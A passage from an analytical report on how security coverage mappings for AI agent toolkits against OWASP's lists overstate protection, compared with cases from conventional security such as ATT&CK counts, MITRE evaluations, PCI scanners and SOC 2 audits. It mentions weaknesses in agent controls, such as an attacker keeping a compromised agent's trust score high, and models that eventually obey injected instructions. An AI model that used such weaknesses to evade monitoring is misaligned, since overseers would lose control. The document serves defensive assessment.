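Even a strict mapping can give a toolkit credit under an entry whose named threat it doesn't address. In the LLM mapping, Microsoft rates training data poisoning as "partial" but explains that the toolkit has no role in training, so the named threat is out of scope. The partial credit is for a component that checks what an agent writes to its memory while running. Microsoft explains this clearly in the text, but in the summary table it rates both this entry and prompt injection simply as "partial".

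Some mappings claim too much because they count a single match as coverage. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a taxonomy of 38 threats to systems that use MCP, links its threats to OWASP's lists and reports that every entry on the 2025 LLM list is "covered by at least one MCP-38 threat". All ten entries on the agentic list also have a match. Vector and embedding weaknesses, for example, count as covered because one MCP threat concerns poor separation between customers who share a system. Poor separation can cause leaks, but an attacker could also plant false documents in an embedding store that has only one customer.

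The rule is acceptable for Shen and colleagues' main purpose, which is to check whether their taxonomy has skipped a topic that OWASP considers important. No control is involved, so "covered" only means that the taxonomy includes something related. But with 38 broad threats and ten broad entries, we would expect every entry to have a match, so the perfect score is weak evidence even of completeness. The links are also loose enough to support opposite conclusions. Shen and colleagues describe three threats, including a tool that changes its behaviour after approval, as having "no OWASP analogue", but place all three under OWASP entries in their table.

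Shen and colleagues report much lower coverage for actual products. They compared five MCP security tools with the 38 threats and report that together the tools cover at most 18. The table beside that number lists only ten different threats, or 17 items counting repeats. Whichever number is right, the five tools leave more than half the threats uncovered. A reader could not tell this from the perfect scores against OWASP's lists.

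AgentShield, a small project, claims "comprehensive coverage" in its *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications — Mapping* because each of its built-in rules maps to one or more OWASP categories. Mapping every rule to a category doesn't show that every category is covered, since a product with a single rule for a single category would meet the same condition.

### The same control in several rows

One control can help against several threats, so repeating it in a mapping isn't necessarily a fault. But readers count rows, and ten favourable verdicts look like ten separate achievements even if several depend on one component and can fail together.

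On the first agentic page, the kill switch supports the verdicts on both unexpected code execution and rogue agents, so the fact that a person has to trigger it weakens both. Trust scoring, which rates agents on their past behaviour, appears under identity abuse and insecure communication, and a falling trust score also helps justify the verdict on rogue agents. An attacker who could keep a compromised agent's score high would weaken all three verdicts. In the LLM mapping, the drift check that never blocks anything appears under both insecure output handling and overreliance.

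Molecule AI gives different verdicts for nearly the same controls. It rates "cascade hallucinations", in which one agent's error becomes another's input, as "covered", citing recorded traces, activity logs and the chance that a person will notice a bad result. However, it adds that the platform doesn't automatically detect hallucinations. For overreliance, where people trust an agent's output too readily, it again relies largely on traces and readable notifications, but rates the threat "partial", partly because the platform has no built-in way to verify outputs. That gap also applies to cascade hallucinations. Logging helps people investigate a cascade afterwards, but by then the wrong result may have passed through several agents.

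A repeated control can reduce the risk in one row and add to it in another. Microsoft lists a tamper-evident audit trail among its protections against rogue agents. In the LLM mapping, Microsoft reported that the toolkit's log stored the full details of each tool call by default, including any passwords or personal data, and called its own security logging "a data leak pathway". Microsoft's MCP mapping, also dated April, describes a component that removes credentials before they reach the audit trail. Microsoft may have fixed part of the problem between the two documents, or the documents may describe different logs.

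### Controls that belong to someone else, or to the future

A verdict can depend on protection that the product doesn't supply. Molecule AI rates prompt injection as "covered" because it isolates each workspace, the container in which an agent runs, so an injection in one cannot reach another's memory or secrets. But the company says it doesn't neutralise injection within a workspace, which is the central case of the threat. It leaves that to the agent's own prompt engineering and "the LLM's alignment", which depend on the customer and the model's developer. The company could have accurately described the threat as "contained to one workspace", which would still have appealed to buyers.

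A threat's rating also depends on which parts of the product the team counts. In its MCP mapping, Microsoft rates supply chain attacks and command injection as "covered" for the whole toolkit, but a second table lists both as only "partial" in each of the five programming-language packages. Microsoft explains that the first table includes proxies and platform services outside the packages. A developer who installs only the Python package and quotes the first table would be claiming more protection than the package provides.

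A mapping can count planned features as existing ones by accident, especially when marketing and engineering documents describe the same plans. In the launch post, Siddique says a "semantic intent classifier", which would judge what a request means, addresses goal hijack. The LLM mapping reports no semantic detection of prompt injection in the toolkit's own code, and Microsoft recommends adding Meta's LlamaFirewall for that purpose. The MCP mapping lists classifier-based intent verification as planned work. The classifier may exist in code the scans did not reach, since they covered four packages and the launch post describes seven. But these pages don't establish that users have it today.

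Microsoft's three mapping documents are also inconsistent about supply chain protection. For ASI04, the first agentic page cites an "AI bill of materials", a record of the models, data and software that an agent depends on, but the evidence is a specification document accompanied by code that consists of sample values. For the LLM mapping, Microsoft found code that does generate a software bill of materials, yet in the revised agentic mapping it says the toolkit has no such feature. There it also says that approval workflows are not built in, although the LLM mapping gives the exact lines where the toolkit asks for human approval. The revised page therefore probably understates what the toolkit does in places. This is less dangerous for a buyer than overstating it, but it suggests that nobody compared the three documents.

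A mapping can easily keep planned improvements out of its ratings. In the MCP mapping, Microsoft rates three threats "partial", describes what is missing from each, and lists the planned improvements in a separate roadmap. Molecule AI likewise assesses its platform "as shipped".

### The wrong list or the wrong edition

Microsoft's LLM mapping cites the 2025 edition in its heading but uses the categories from the 2023 edition, as the request for the mapping had specified. Microsoft discloses this at the top and adds preliminary notes on two categories that were new in 2025. Quoting a row by number can still mislead readers. The only entry out of scope is LLM10, which was Model Theft in 2023 and became Unbounded Consumption in 2025. A customer who looked up LLM10 in the newer list would conclude that the toolkit doesn't deal with runaway usage, although it enforces some limits.

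The revised agentic mapping has the opposite problem, one entry too many. It counts eleven OWASP risks and rates eight "full" and three "partial". The eleventh, Agent Untraceability, isn't on OWASP's agentic Top 10, though it resembles entry T8 in *Threats and Mitigations*. Agent Untraceability is rated "full", so removing it leaves seven "full" and three "partial" ratings for OWASP's ten entries.

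More often, a mapping has the right number of entries under the wrong names. The "agt verify" command uses the labels ASI-01 to ASI-10, but most of the names beside them aren't OWASP's. TapPass' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic AI*, from another small vendor, has a different set of names and "Full" in all ten rows, the kind of claim that OWASP discouraged for its web list. Four of the numbers show how far the lists diverge:

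| Number | OWASP's entry | Microsoft's "agt verify" | TapPass |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI04 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Unauthorized Escalation | Insufficient Output Validation |
| ASI06 | Memory & Context Poisoning | Insufficient Logging | Multi-Agent Delegation |
| ASI08 | Cascading Failures | Policy Bypass | Inadequate Sandboxing |
| ASI09 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | Supply Chain Integrity | Insufficient Logging |

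TapPass assesses some of OWASP's threats under different numbers, such as memory poisoning, which it lists as ASI05. It has no row for supply chain vulnerabilities, cascading failures or human-agent trust exploitation, so its ten "Full" verdicts leave at least three of OWASP's entries unassessed. Its controls may be good, but verdicts based on a different list don't show how they perform against OWASP's.

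Molecule AI's page has the same fault, even though the company calls it an "honest coverage report". It numbers its entries A01 to A10, but several, such as sensitive information disclosure and overreliance, are closer to OWASP's LLM lists than to the agentic one. The label is otherwise fair. Molecule AI defines its three verdicts, describes the remaining risk under each "covered" entry, and gives itself two "not covered" verdicts, including one for excessive permissions because every authenticated workspace can use all 87 of the platform's tools. However, its definition of "covered" is weak. A threat qualifies once the platform has some specific protection against it, even if the agent's own behaviour leaves part of the danger in place, and on an agent platform that part can be large. The company's candour about gaps makes its five favourable verdicts more believable, so readers may be less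 inclined to check the definition or compare the entry names with OWASP's.

Wrong names can spread from one project to another. *Agent OWASP ASI Compliance Check* is a set of instructions for assessing an agent's code against what it presents as OWASP's list. Its ten items cover the same subjects in the same order as those in "agt verify", with logging as the sixth. A developer whose agent keeps good logs could pass the sixth check and tell a customer that the agent meets ASI06. If the customer looked up ASI06 on OWASP's list, they would find memory poisoning and believe the developer had dealt with it.

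## What happened when conventional security counted coverage?

Companies counted security coverage long before anyone sold AI agents, and researchers have had time to check some of the counts. Most of the evidence concerns two practices. Vendors of detection software count the attacker techniques their products recognise, and companies attest to customers or the government that they meet a security standard.

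Coverage counts went wrong in three ways. Some were accurate but measured something other than protection, and others were false. Some standards also had gaps, so a company could meet every requirement and still be easy to attack. A reviewer needs to look for all three problems, because checking a company's answers can expose a false count but not a gap in the standard.

### Accurate counts of the wrong thing

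ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of what attackers do to conventional computer networks, dates from 2013 and has three levels. A tactic is an attacker's aim, such as getting hold of credentials. A technique is a general way to achieve that aim, such as copying the passwords that an operating system stores. A procedure is what a particular attacker did, including the program and command used. Version 11 of the catalogue lists 14 tactics and 191 techniques for company networks.

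Endpoint detection products watch a company's laptops and servers for signs of an attack. They rely mostly on rules that analysts write, and most rules are labeled with at least one technique. For example, one Carbon Black rule flags anyone using a Windows utility to clear the event logs, except in a few harmless cases, and is labeled T1070 Indicator Removal. A product is usually counted as covering a technique if at least one of its rules has that label.

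Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024) found 19 vendors that cited ATT&CK in their advertising, as reported in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* To test how meaningful coverage counts were, they counted the techniques covered by three commercial products' rules as of October 2022, then counted again after removing every rule that the vendor had scored as low or medium.

| Product | Labelled rules | Techniques covered, out of 191 | Coverage | Coverage from high-scoring rules only |
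|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 867 | 105 | 55% | 46% (by severity) |
| Splunk | 911 | 100 | 52% | 25% (by risk) |
| Elastic | 473 | 92 | 48% | 26% (by risk) |

A risk score combines severity, the damage an attack could do, with confidence, the chance that an alert means a real attack. The fall to about a quarter applies only to Splunk and Elastic, because Carbon Black publishes no risk score. Carbon Black's smaller fall doesn't show that its rules are better, because Splunk also kept 46% when Virkud and colleagues filtered Splunk's rules by confidence alone.

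A low-scoring rule can still add context to another alert. But according to Splunk's documentation and Carbon Black's staff, such rules have less operational value, and a busy analyst may never look at the alerts they raise. A buyer who reads "52%" can't tell that half of that coverage depends on low-scoring rules.

The researchers counted a fourth set of rules, Sigma, separately. Sigma is a public collection with hundreds of contributors, and its 2,195 labelled rules cover 79% of the techniques, far more than any of the commercial products. It may also have the least uniform quality control, and its coverage also falls when the less critical rules are removed. Ranking the four sets by coverage would put Sigma first but wouldn't show whether its rules work.

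### Why no product covers everything

None of the three commercial products has a rule for 53 of the 191 techniques. Three of the researchers read MITRE's descriptions of the 53 and looked for reasons:

| Likely reason | Techniques | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No effective way to detect it | 21 | Malware that runs only in the environment its author chose |
| The target isn't a computer that the product watches | 13 | Compromised cloud servers |
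| Detection depends on the customer's own applications | 9 | Theft of an application's access token |
| MITRE's advice on detection is too vague | 9 | Copying data from a configuration repository |
| The activity takes place on someone else's platform | 8 | Reading a company's social media to plan an attack |
| Four rarer reasons | 1 to 4 each | Malicious hardware added to a computer |
| Unknown | 2 | Looking through a user's browser information |

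Some techniques have more than one reason, so the numbers add up to more than 53. These are the researchers' explanations, not the vendors', but many are hard to dispute. For example, software on a laptop can't detect a stranger reading the company's social media pages. For 14 of the 21 techniques in the top row, MITRE acknowledges that its suggested detection method works poorly.

A vendor could still reach 100% by writing rules for these techniques. Many of those rules would raise alarms about ordinary work, and analysts would have to read through the false alarms to find the real attacks, so customers could be less safe with higher coverage. The vendors had a financial reason to fill the gaps but, to their credit, left them open.

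### The same attack under different labels

Coverage figures are comparable only if vendors label the same attack the same way. Virkud and colleagues found 37 threats, such as a piece of malware or a group of attackers, that at least two of the commercial products name in their rules. No two products shared a technique label for 19 of these threats, and the products agreed completely on only one threat.

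Some of this disagreement is harmless. FIN7, a criminal group, does many different things, and two vendors may have written rules for different ones. But the researchers also found nearly identical rules with different labels. Elastic and Splunk both look for a network lookup tool run with certain options, and Splunk's rule includes one more option than Elastic's. Elastic labels this as a way to control a compromised machine remotely, while Splunk labels it as a way to steal data. If a company had no other rule for either technique and switched products, its coverage table would show one gap closing and another opening, even though the software would detect almost the same commands.

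A member of MITRE's staff told the researchers that such diversity might even be good. That is reasonable if the label is meant to help an analyst understand an alert, because both readings of the command are plausible, and the diversity is a problem only when someone adds up the labels.

Attackers and detection rules both work at the level of procedures, but coverage is counted by technique. A technique can have any number of procedures, and a rule for one of them is enough to mark it as covered. MITRE warns its users not to shout "Bingo" when they have covered a technique, and not to assume that detecting one method of performing it is sufficient.

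Many buyers overlook the warning. Staff at a company that assesses cyber risk told Virkud and colleagues that customers often chose products based on advertised coverage and took 90% coverage to mean "90% secure".

### Coverage in systems that companies actually run

Virkud and colleagues counted the rules that vendors offer, but a customer may switch some of them off or never collect the data the rules need. CardinalOps, a security company, studies the rules in live SIEM systems, which gather logs from across a company's network and search them for attacks. Its 2025 study drew on hundreds of these systems and more than 13,000 different rules, according to BetaNews' *Enterprise SIEMs are detecting only 21 percent of threat techniques*.

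Help Net Security's *Enterprise SIEMs miss 79% of known MITRE ATT&CK techniques* reports that the average system had rules for 21% of ATT&CK's techniques, and that the average organisation covered four of the ten techniques attackers used most. On average, 13% of the rules could never fire, for instance because a field they searched for was missing from the logs.

The difference between about 50% coverage on offer and 21% in use isn't an exact measure of how much coverage is lost between the two, because the two studies looked at different products and different versions of ATT&CK. But the broken rules alone show that a rule can carry the right label and still do nothing. Microsoft found much the same fault in its agent toolkit.

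CardinalOps has a commercial interest in low coverage figures because it sells a platform that "continuously assesses and strengthens" a customer's detection coverage (CardinalOps, 2024). Its claim that companies already collect enough data to detect over 90% of the techniques deserves particular caution, because having the data doesn't always make it possible to write a useful rule. For example, a log may record every time someone lists the files in a folder, but attackers do this and employees do it all day, so the log alone may not distinguish them.

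CardinalOps reported 19% coverage and 18% broken rules in 2024. Both figures improved the following year, but the trend is also less certain than it looks because the 2024 study analysed only 3,000 rules. The meaning of a coverage figure can also easily change when it is reported. The title of Alger's (2024) report on that study, *Only 19% of MITRE ATT&CK tactics are covered by SIEMs*, refers to tactics, of which there are only 14, but the 19% is 38 out of 201 techniques.

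### How a MITRE test became "100%"

MITRE also tests products. In each round, its testers copy the methods of one or two known groups of attackers in a laboratory network where vendors have installed their software. MITRE publishes what each product detected at each small step of the attack. The lowest result is "none". "Telemetry" means that the product recorded the event but raised no alarm because it didn't judge the event malicious. The higher categories mean that the product raised an alarm, with varying amounts of explanation of what the attacker was doing and why. MITRE doesn't rank the products or give them an overall score, so vendors can calculate their own.

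CrowdStrike, one of the largest vendors, announced 100% detection coverage across all 20 steps of the 2020 round. Shen, Li and colleagues (2024) reexamined the published results in *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* and found that the 20 steps consisted of 174 substeps. CrowdStrike's product missed 22 of these, recorded 88 without raising an alarm, and raised an alarm for the remaining 64.

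In the same test, CrowdStrike's product detected something in 100% of the steps, recorded 87% of the substeps and raised an alarm for 37% of them. The researchers consider the vendor's claim inconsistent with these results. But it may be literally true if a step counts as detected when the product detects any part of it. The researchers also report similar problems with other vendors' claims.

The lowest of the three figures may not be the fairest, because a defender doesn't need an alarm for every substep. One early alarm could be enough to stop the attack. Some substeps also matter much more than others. In a later round, the attackers loaded a malicious file that carried out much of what followed, and a product that missed this would have struggled to connect later events with earlier ones. A percentage of steps or substeps doesn't show whether the product caught the ones that mattered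 most.

MITRE also notes which detections came late and which appeared only after a change to the product's configuration during the test. Readers can't tell from the percentage alone how many detections were late or needed a configuration change.

*MITRE ATT&CK Evals*, by an analyst at the research firm Forrester, gives two more reasons to distrust a perfect result. The tests imitate well-known groups whose methods are already public, so detecting them should be the minimum expected of a product. And a product that raises an alarm for every technique will probably raise many false alarms. Some security teams would prefer a product that records common activity without raising an alarm and lets them search it later.

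### What the counts are still good for

The critics of coverage scores still find ATT&CK useful. Virkud and colleagues call it a "fantastic knowledge base" and recommend it for explaining alerts. Forrester's analyst thinks the test results are valuable because they show a security team where its product is weak and where to add other tools, such as email or identity protection.

Comparing coverage can reveal useful differences. ATT&CK has 30 techniques for discovery, the stage at which an attacker explores a network. The three commercial products in Virkud and colleagues' study together cover 24 of these techniques but have only eight in common. A company that owns one of the products can use the list of techniques it misses to consider whether it needs another product or whether its engineers could write a few rules instead.

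An empty cell is generally more informative than a full one. If a product has no rule for a technique, someone should find out why, whereas a full cell may depend on a single weak rule. Even so, an empty cell doesn't prove there is a gap. The product might detect the attack with a differently labeled rule, as with the network lookup tool, or it might be that no such product could detect the technique. The engineer has to read the rules to find out.

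This defence works for people who use the count to decide what to examine next, but not for a buyer who has only the total, because two products with 50% coverage can have quite different gaps.

### False counts

So far, the counts have mostly been accurate. Companies that assess themselves against a security standard can also simply report the wrong number.

MORSECORP, a US defence contractor, had to implement all the controls in SP 800-171, NIST's rules for protecting sensitive government information. Contractors assess themselves and report a score between -203 and 110 to the Department of Defense. MORSECORP reported 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, an outside consultant told the company its true score was -142. It left the higher score in the government's system until June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena about its security.

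The company admitted these facts when it agreed to pay $4.6 million, according to the US Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration* reports that the consultant had found 78% of the required measures missing. That is far too many to be explained by disagreement over a few borderline controls.

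The Department of Justice alleged that MORSECORP knew it wasn't meeting its contracts' security requirements. The admitted facts don't establish whether anyone at the company knew that the score of 104 was wrong when they reported it, but the company knew of the lower score for eleven months before correcting it. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) describes the case as the first settlement under the False Claims Act, the US law against defrauding the government, to rest on a contractor's failure to update its own score after a worse outside assessment. A verdict in a published mapping likewise needs a date and an owner, because a later test may show that it is wrong.

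It is a single case, and it came to light because a whistleblower sued. It can't show how many other contractors report inflated scores.

### Outside checks that passed almost anyone

Independent assessors seem the obvious remedy for false self-assessments, and the payment card industry has used them for years. Shops that accept cards online must comply with a security standard called PCI DSS. The largest undergo an audit on their premises, but most only fill in a questionnaire about themselves and pass a remote scan by an approved company.

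Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested the scanners by building an online shop that should fail, with 35 security flaws they could switch on and off. An outside scanner could in principle detect 29 of them. The other six concerned how the shop stored passwords and card data, which no one can check from outside. The researchers then paid six scanning services, priced from $250 to $2,995 a year, to examine the shop.

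All six certified it while it still had major flaws, such as sending sensitive information over an unencrypted connection. None of the approved scanning companies detected SQL injection, a common attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Some scanners detected a database that anyone on the internet could reach but issued the certificate anyway, even though this flaw should have meant an automatic failure.

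Five of the six services broke the industry's rules for scanners according to the paper's main text, but all six did according to its abstract. The finding about certificates is the same in both places.

Rahaman and colleagues also built a gentler scanner, ran it on 1,203 real shopping sites, and found that 86% had at least one violation that should have disqualified them. This suggests that the problem wasn't confined to the researchers' artificial shop, though it doesn't prove that a scanning company had approved each of those sites.

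The researchers planted the flaws themselves, so they knew what the scans should find. That makes this stronger evidence than any comparison of documents. Incentives may help explain the result. A shop chooses and pays its scanning company, so a strict scanner could lose customers to a lenient one.

### The allegations against Delve

A more recent dispute is about whether auditors tested anything at all. Delve is a start-up whose software helps companies prepare for audits such as SOC 2, in which an independent accountant reports on a company's security controls. Many American businesses require a SOC 2 report from a vendor before they buy. In March 2026 an anonymous customer accused Delve of writing the auditors' conclusions itself and having willing audit firms sign them (deepdelver, 2026, *Delve*).

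The accusation relies on leaked draft reports. According to deepdelver, 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports contain the same ungrammatical or meaningless sentences, and some drafts contained the auditor's conclusions before the client had supplied a description of its business. In all 259 reports of the more demanding type, for which the auditor has to test controls over several months, the same four controls "could not be tested". The reasons given were also the same in every report, namely that the company had not suffered a security incident, lost a customer or made a significant change in key staff.

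Delve denies producing false reports. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* states that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports, that its templates are only starting points, and that overlap between reports is normal because companies adopt standard controls. In a later post, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, chief executive Kaushik conceded that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". He offered customers free new audits and said that Delve was removing some audit firms from its network. He also called the leak a cyberattack and the posts a smear campaign built on fabricated claims and selective screenshots. The MIT student newspaper The Tech (2026) reported that Delve has since left the start-up programme Y Combinator, which Delve's co-founder called "parting ways".

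The allegations remain contested, and their author is anonymous. Delve's argument about standard controls explains well why hundreds of companies would list the same measures, but much less convincingly why 259 companies would all have lost no customers. Delve could reply that the documents were drafts that auditors would correct later, but deepdelver compared several drafts with the published versions and found that only the signature differed.

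Whatever the truth about Delve, identical results should worry a reviewer, because real tests of 259 companies would produce some variation. At least one of the four conclusions combined "no exceptions noted" with the admission that no test was possible, so a reader could mistake an untested control for one that had passed. Customers who relied on such reports may be liable if the certificates turn out to be flawed, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026).

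### Standards with holes

A company can answer every question truthfully, have a careful auditor confirm the answers, and still be insecure if the standard requires the wrong things. Auditors certified the American retailer Target as compliant with the payment card standard in September 2013, and two months later it suffered a large data breach. We can't tell from this alone whether the standard was inadequate, the audit was careless, or something had changed in between.

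Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020), in *Compliance Cautions*, separated these possibilities by assuming perfect compliance. They read three American standards, which protect tax records, payment cards and the electric grid, and asked what could go wrong in an organisation that did exactly what each line required. At least three researchers examined each standard independently, and they discarded any problem they couldn't all agree on.

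They found 148 problems. Some requirements would expose sensitive data, and some were impossible to enforce as written. Others left out a necessary step or were vague enough to be followed in different ways, one of them unsafe. For example, deadlines and responsibilities were often unclear.

Four outside experts who worked with the standards professionally assessed 49 of the problems. They confirmed 36 from their own experience, considered ten plausible and rejected three. We can't assume they would have confirmed the same share of the remaining 99, because the researchers prioritized the most serious problems for this assessment. But the experts' jobs depended on these standards, so they would have had more reason to play problems down than to exaggerate them.

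All four experts had seen auditors use compliance standards as checklists, although NIST insists that compliance programmes were never meant to be used that way. Companies also adapt to the audit. Some do the required work shortly before the auditor arrives and neglect it afterwards. Others rearrange their networks so that fewer machines fall within the audit's scope. The rearranged network may then meet every requirement, even though the machines outside the scope are no safer than before.

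Many organisations know that the standards fall short. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up study, examined the measures that organisations add on their own to fill the gaps they see. Unlike a false count, these gaps can't be fixed by hiring a stricter auditor, because the company has already passed honestly. Someone has to find out what the standard leaves out, and then either amend the standard or go beyond it. The 2020 study led to one change in the payment card standard, although the researchers found no clear procedure for reporting such problems.

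### What carries over to AI agents

None of these studies examined an AI agent, so we can't use them to estimate how often agent mappings exaggerate coverage. But some of the causes have little to do with the technology, so we should expect to see them again with agents.

Virkud and colleagues concluded that 191 techniques were too coarse for a coverage count to measure security. OWASP's agentic list is coarser still, with ten entries. A buyer can learn little about coverage of a technique from a single rule for one procedure, and even less about coverage of "Agent Goal Hijack" from a single control, because an attacker can attempt it through any text the agent reads.

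Gaps in the list will also carry over. Nguyen and colleagues found threats that no framework includes, and these are equivalent to the problems that Stevens and colleagues found in the compliance standards.

Other comparisons are weaker. ATT&CK records what attackers have already done, whereas OWASP relied on expert judgement for its agentic entries. Even an accurate count against the agentic list is therefore partly a count of threats that experts fear, rather than of real attacker behaviour.

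An endpoint product has to detect attackers on computers that other people designed, and it can't detect some techniques at all. A team that builds its own agent can instead prevent some threats by design, so a reviewer shouldn't treat every "covered" as a sign of exaggeration.

Agents are harder to test, however. A detection rule that fires on a command will fire on the same command tomorrow unless someone changes the logs or the rule. A language model may ignore a malicious instruction several times and then obey it, or obey a slightly reworded version. Passing one test therefore justifies less confidence in an agent's defences than in a conventional rule. Testers could still run a planted-flaw experiment like the one with the online shop, but they would have to repeat and vary each attack.

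The legal position also differs, because MORSECORP had a government contract that required specific controls and an official system for reporting its score, and OWASP's lists have neither. A vendor that exaggerates in a mapping could still face trouble under consumer protection law, which covers misleading claims more generally. *Oregon and Virginia sue SpaceX over what Grok's makers said about safety* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the two states sued the companies behind the chatbot Grok in November 2026, alleging that they told users their safeguards were effective while Grok was producing sexualised images of children and of adults who hadn't consented. The allegations concern a chatbot, not a threat mapping, but Virginia's case rests entirely on misrepresentation and concealment, so it depends on what the companies told people about their safeguards as well as on how well the safeguards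 worked.

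## How should verdicts be graded, and do mappers agree on them?

A mapper who can only tick a box or leave it blank has no good way to record a control that partly addresses a threat. The customer-service agent's tool allowlist stops some attempts to manipulate the agent's goals but not others, so a tick would exaggerate its effect and a blank would hide it. *AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Policy Assessment* (Saha and Shukla, 2026) describes the consequences of both mistakes for organisations that check their written policies against NIST's controls. Reviewers who treat an incomplete policy as sufficient create false assurance, and those who treat it as absent create unnecessary work.

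Grading depends on the distinction between relevance and sufficiency. A policy that requires regular reviews of who has access to a system is relevant to a control on access reviews, but it isn't sufficient if it doesn't specify who does the reviews and how often. Mappers can establish relevance quickly by finding a related feature or passage, and a tick often means only that they found one. Judging sufficiency takes longer, because the mapper has to determine which variants of the threat the control covers, and whether it blocks them, raises an alarm or only helps with cleanup afterwards. A grade is useful if mappers have to answer those questions to assign it.

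### MITRE's rubric for grading controls

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a MITRE centre, uses its *Scoring Rubric* to map the security features of platforms such as AWS and Azure to ATT&CK techniques. Assessors can give a feature three separate scores for each technique. "Protect" covers preventing the technique or limiting its impact, "detect" covers noticing it, and "respond" covers dealing with an attack that has already succeeded.

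| Score | Protect | Detect | Respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Low coverage of the technique | Low or uncertain coverage | Gives an analyst useful information |
| Partial | Medium to high coverage, but acts only every few hours or days | Medium to high coverage, but slow or of doubtful accuracy | Contains the damage, for example by disabling an account |
| Significant | High coverage, within seconds or a few minutes | High coverage, few errors, within seconds or a few minutes | Removes the threat, for example by deleting malware |

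Scoring detection and protection separately keeps a control that only detects attacks from being mistaken for one that stops them. A monitor that reliably spots a hijacked agent within seconds could earn "significant" for detection and nothing for protection, and a buyer would see that someone still has to stop the agent.

Three factors determine the scores. Coverage is how much of the described behaviour the control deals with. To judge it against realistic behaviour, assessors also read ATT&CK's examples of real attacks. Timing is how often the control operates. A nightly scan is too late for an agent that can email a customer list in a second. Accuracy, which applies to detection, depends on how many false alarms the control raises and how many attacks it misses.

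Coverage matters most because low coverage caps the score. A control that stops one variant instantly and perfectly still gets "minimal" for the whole technique if it does nothing about most of the others. The allowlist would probably get "significant" for protection against leaks that need a forbidden tool, since it acts before the tool runs. It would get "minimal" for the whole entry on goal manipulation, which OWASP illustrates with five scenarios, unless it stopped most of them.

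The centre also advises assessors to leave out the many controls that could technically help but never would in practice, instead of listing them with a low score. Assessors who are inclined to give a control "minimal" against one narrow form of a technique should ask whether anyone would really use it for that purpose. This advice would have removed the data backups that the Secure Controls Framework links to password theft. The centre also disregards attacks that can't happen, so techniques that work only on Apple's computers don't count against a feature of a platform that barely supports those computers.

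The rubric still leaves much to the assessor. It gives no numbers for "medium" and "high", and the centre lets the assessor decide how far a missed variant should lower the score. A control that acts instantly but has medium coverage doesn't quite match any row for protection. Accuracy isn't a factor for protection, so if a filter that relies on a language model blocks an attack only some of the time, the assessor has to count that weakness under coverage.

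### Four reasons an entry can lack a favourable verdict

Teams also need labels for entries that get no grade, because a blank cell can mean at least four things, each with different consequences for the reader.

| Verdict | Meaning | Example for the customer-service agent |
|---|---|---|
| Not covered | The threat applies and no control addresses it | An attacker traps the agent in endless self-analysis |
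| Not applicable | The threat cannot occur in this system | Someone poisons the long-term memory of an agent that has none |
| Out of scope | The threat may apply, but the mapper did not set out to assess it | Someone poisons the training data of a model that the team rents |
| Untested | A control exists, but nobody has checked whether it works | The team has just installed a filter for incoming email |

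Only "not applicable" is good news, and it needs a reason and a date because it can become false when the agent changes, for example when a developer adds memory. An "out of scope" verdict should include the name of whoever is responsible instead.

The choice of verdict labels also changes the score. Suppose a mapping of ten entries has four verdicts of "covered", two of "not covered", two of "untested", one of "out of scope" and one of "not applicable". Coverage is 40% of all ten entries. Dropping the "not applicable" entry raises it to 44%, which is fair. Also dropping the "out of scope" entry raises it to 50%, and dropping the "untested" ones as well raises it to 67%, although the agent is no safer.

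Teams use verdicts such as "represented" and "out of scope" in different ways, so a mapping has to define them. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026), a set of test attacks "represents" an OWASP threat if at least one of the attacks is an example of it. By that standard, the set represents 11 of 25 threats and partly represents three more. The definition clearly does not require the set to cover every variant of a threat. The remaining 11 threats are labeled "out of scope", which here means only that the set contains no example of them. A product team should label such threats "untested" instead, or readers will assume that someone else is responsible for them.

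Missing information also needs careful labelling. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 public disclosures about agents that failed, came under attack or proved vulnerable, and links them to the entries of OWASP's agentic Top 10. It marks 36 records as outside the list's scope to distinguish them from records left unlabelled by mistake. For 390 records, the sources don't show how any safeguard performed. The registry marks this as unknown and doesn't count the missing information as evidence that there was no safeguard.

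A mapper can mark which parts of a mapping are unverified. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to a coding agent, includes a crosswalk to seventeen outside frameworks. It labels the control numbers from one of them, ISO 27001, "unverified" because the standard is behind a paywall and only secondary summaries were available. Readers who have the standard then know to check those numbers.

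### How the cut-off makes the headline

To summarize a graded mapping as a single number, mappers have to decide which grades count as coverage. Nguyen and colleagues show how much the number depends on that decision. They scored the sixteen frameworks against their 193 agent threats, giving 1 for minimal guidance, 2 for moderate or indirect guidance, and 3 for direct and specific mitigation. They counted a threat as covered if it scored at least 2.

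| Framework | Covered if 2 is enough | Covered if only 3 counts |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative | 65.3% | 14.5% |
| US defence department's generative AI toolkit | 62.2% | 4.7% |
| ATFAA-SHIELD, a framework for agents | 62.2% | 3.1% |
| MITRE ATLAS | 52.8% | 9.8% |
| US Government Accountability Office's AI framework | 40.9% | 0% |

OWASP's initiative has at least moderate guidance on 126 of the threats (65.3%) but direct mitigation for only 28 (14.5%), so its promoters and critics could accurately quote very different figures from the same scores. Counting only direct mitigation also changes the ranking. ATLAS rises from fourth place to second, while the Government Accountability Office's framework drops from two-fifths of the threats to none. That framework gives auditors questions to ask about an AI system and contains no specific technical controls, so the drop reflects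 its purpose more than its quality.

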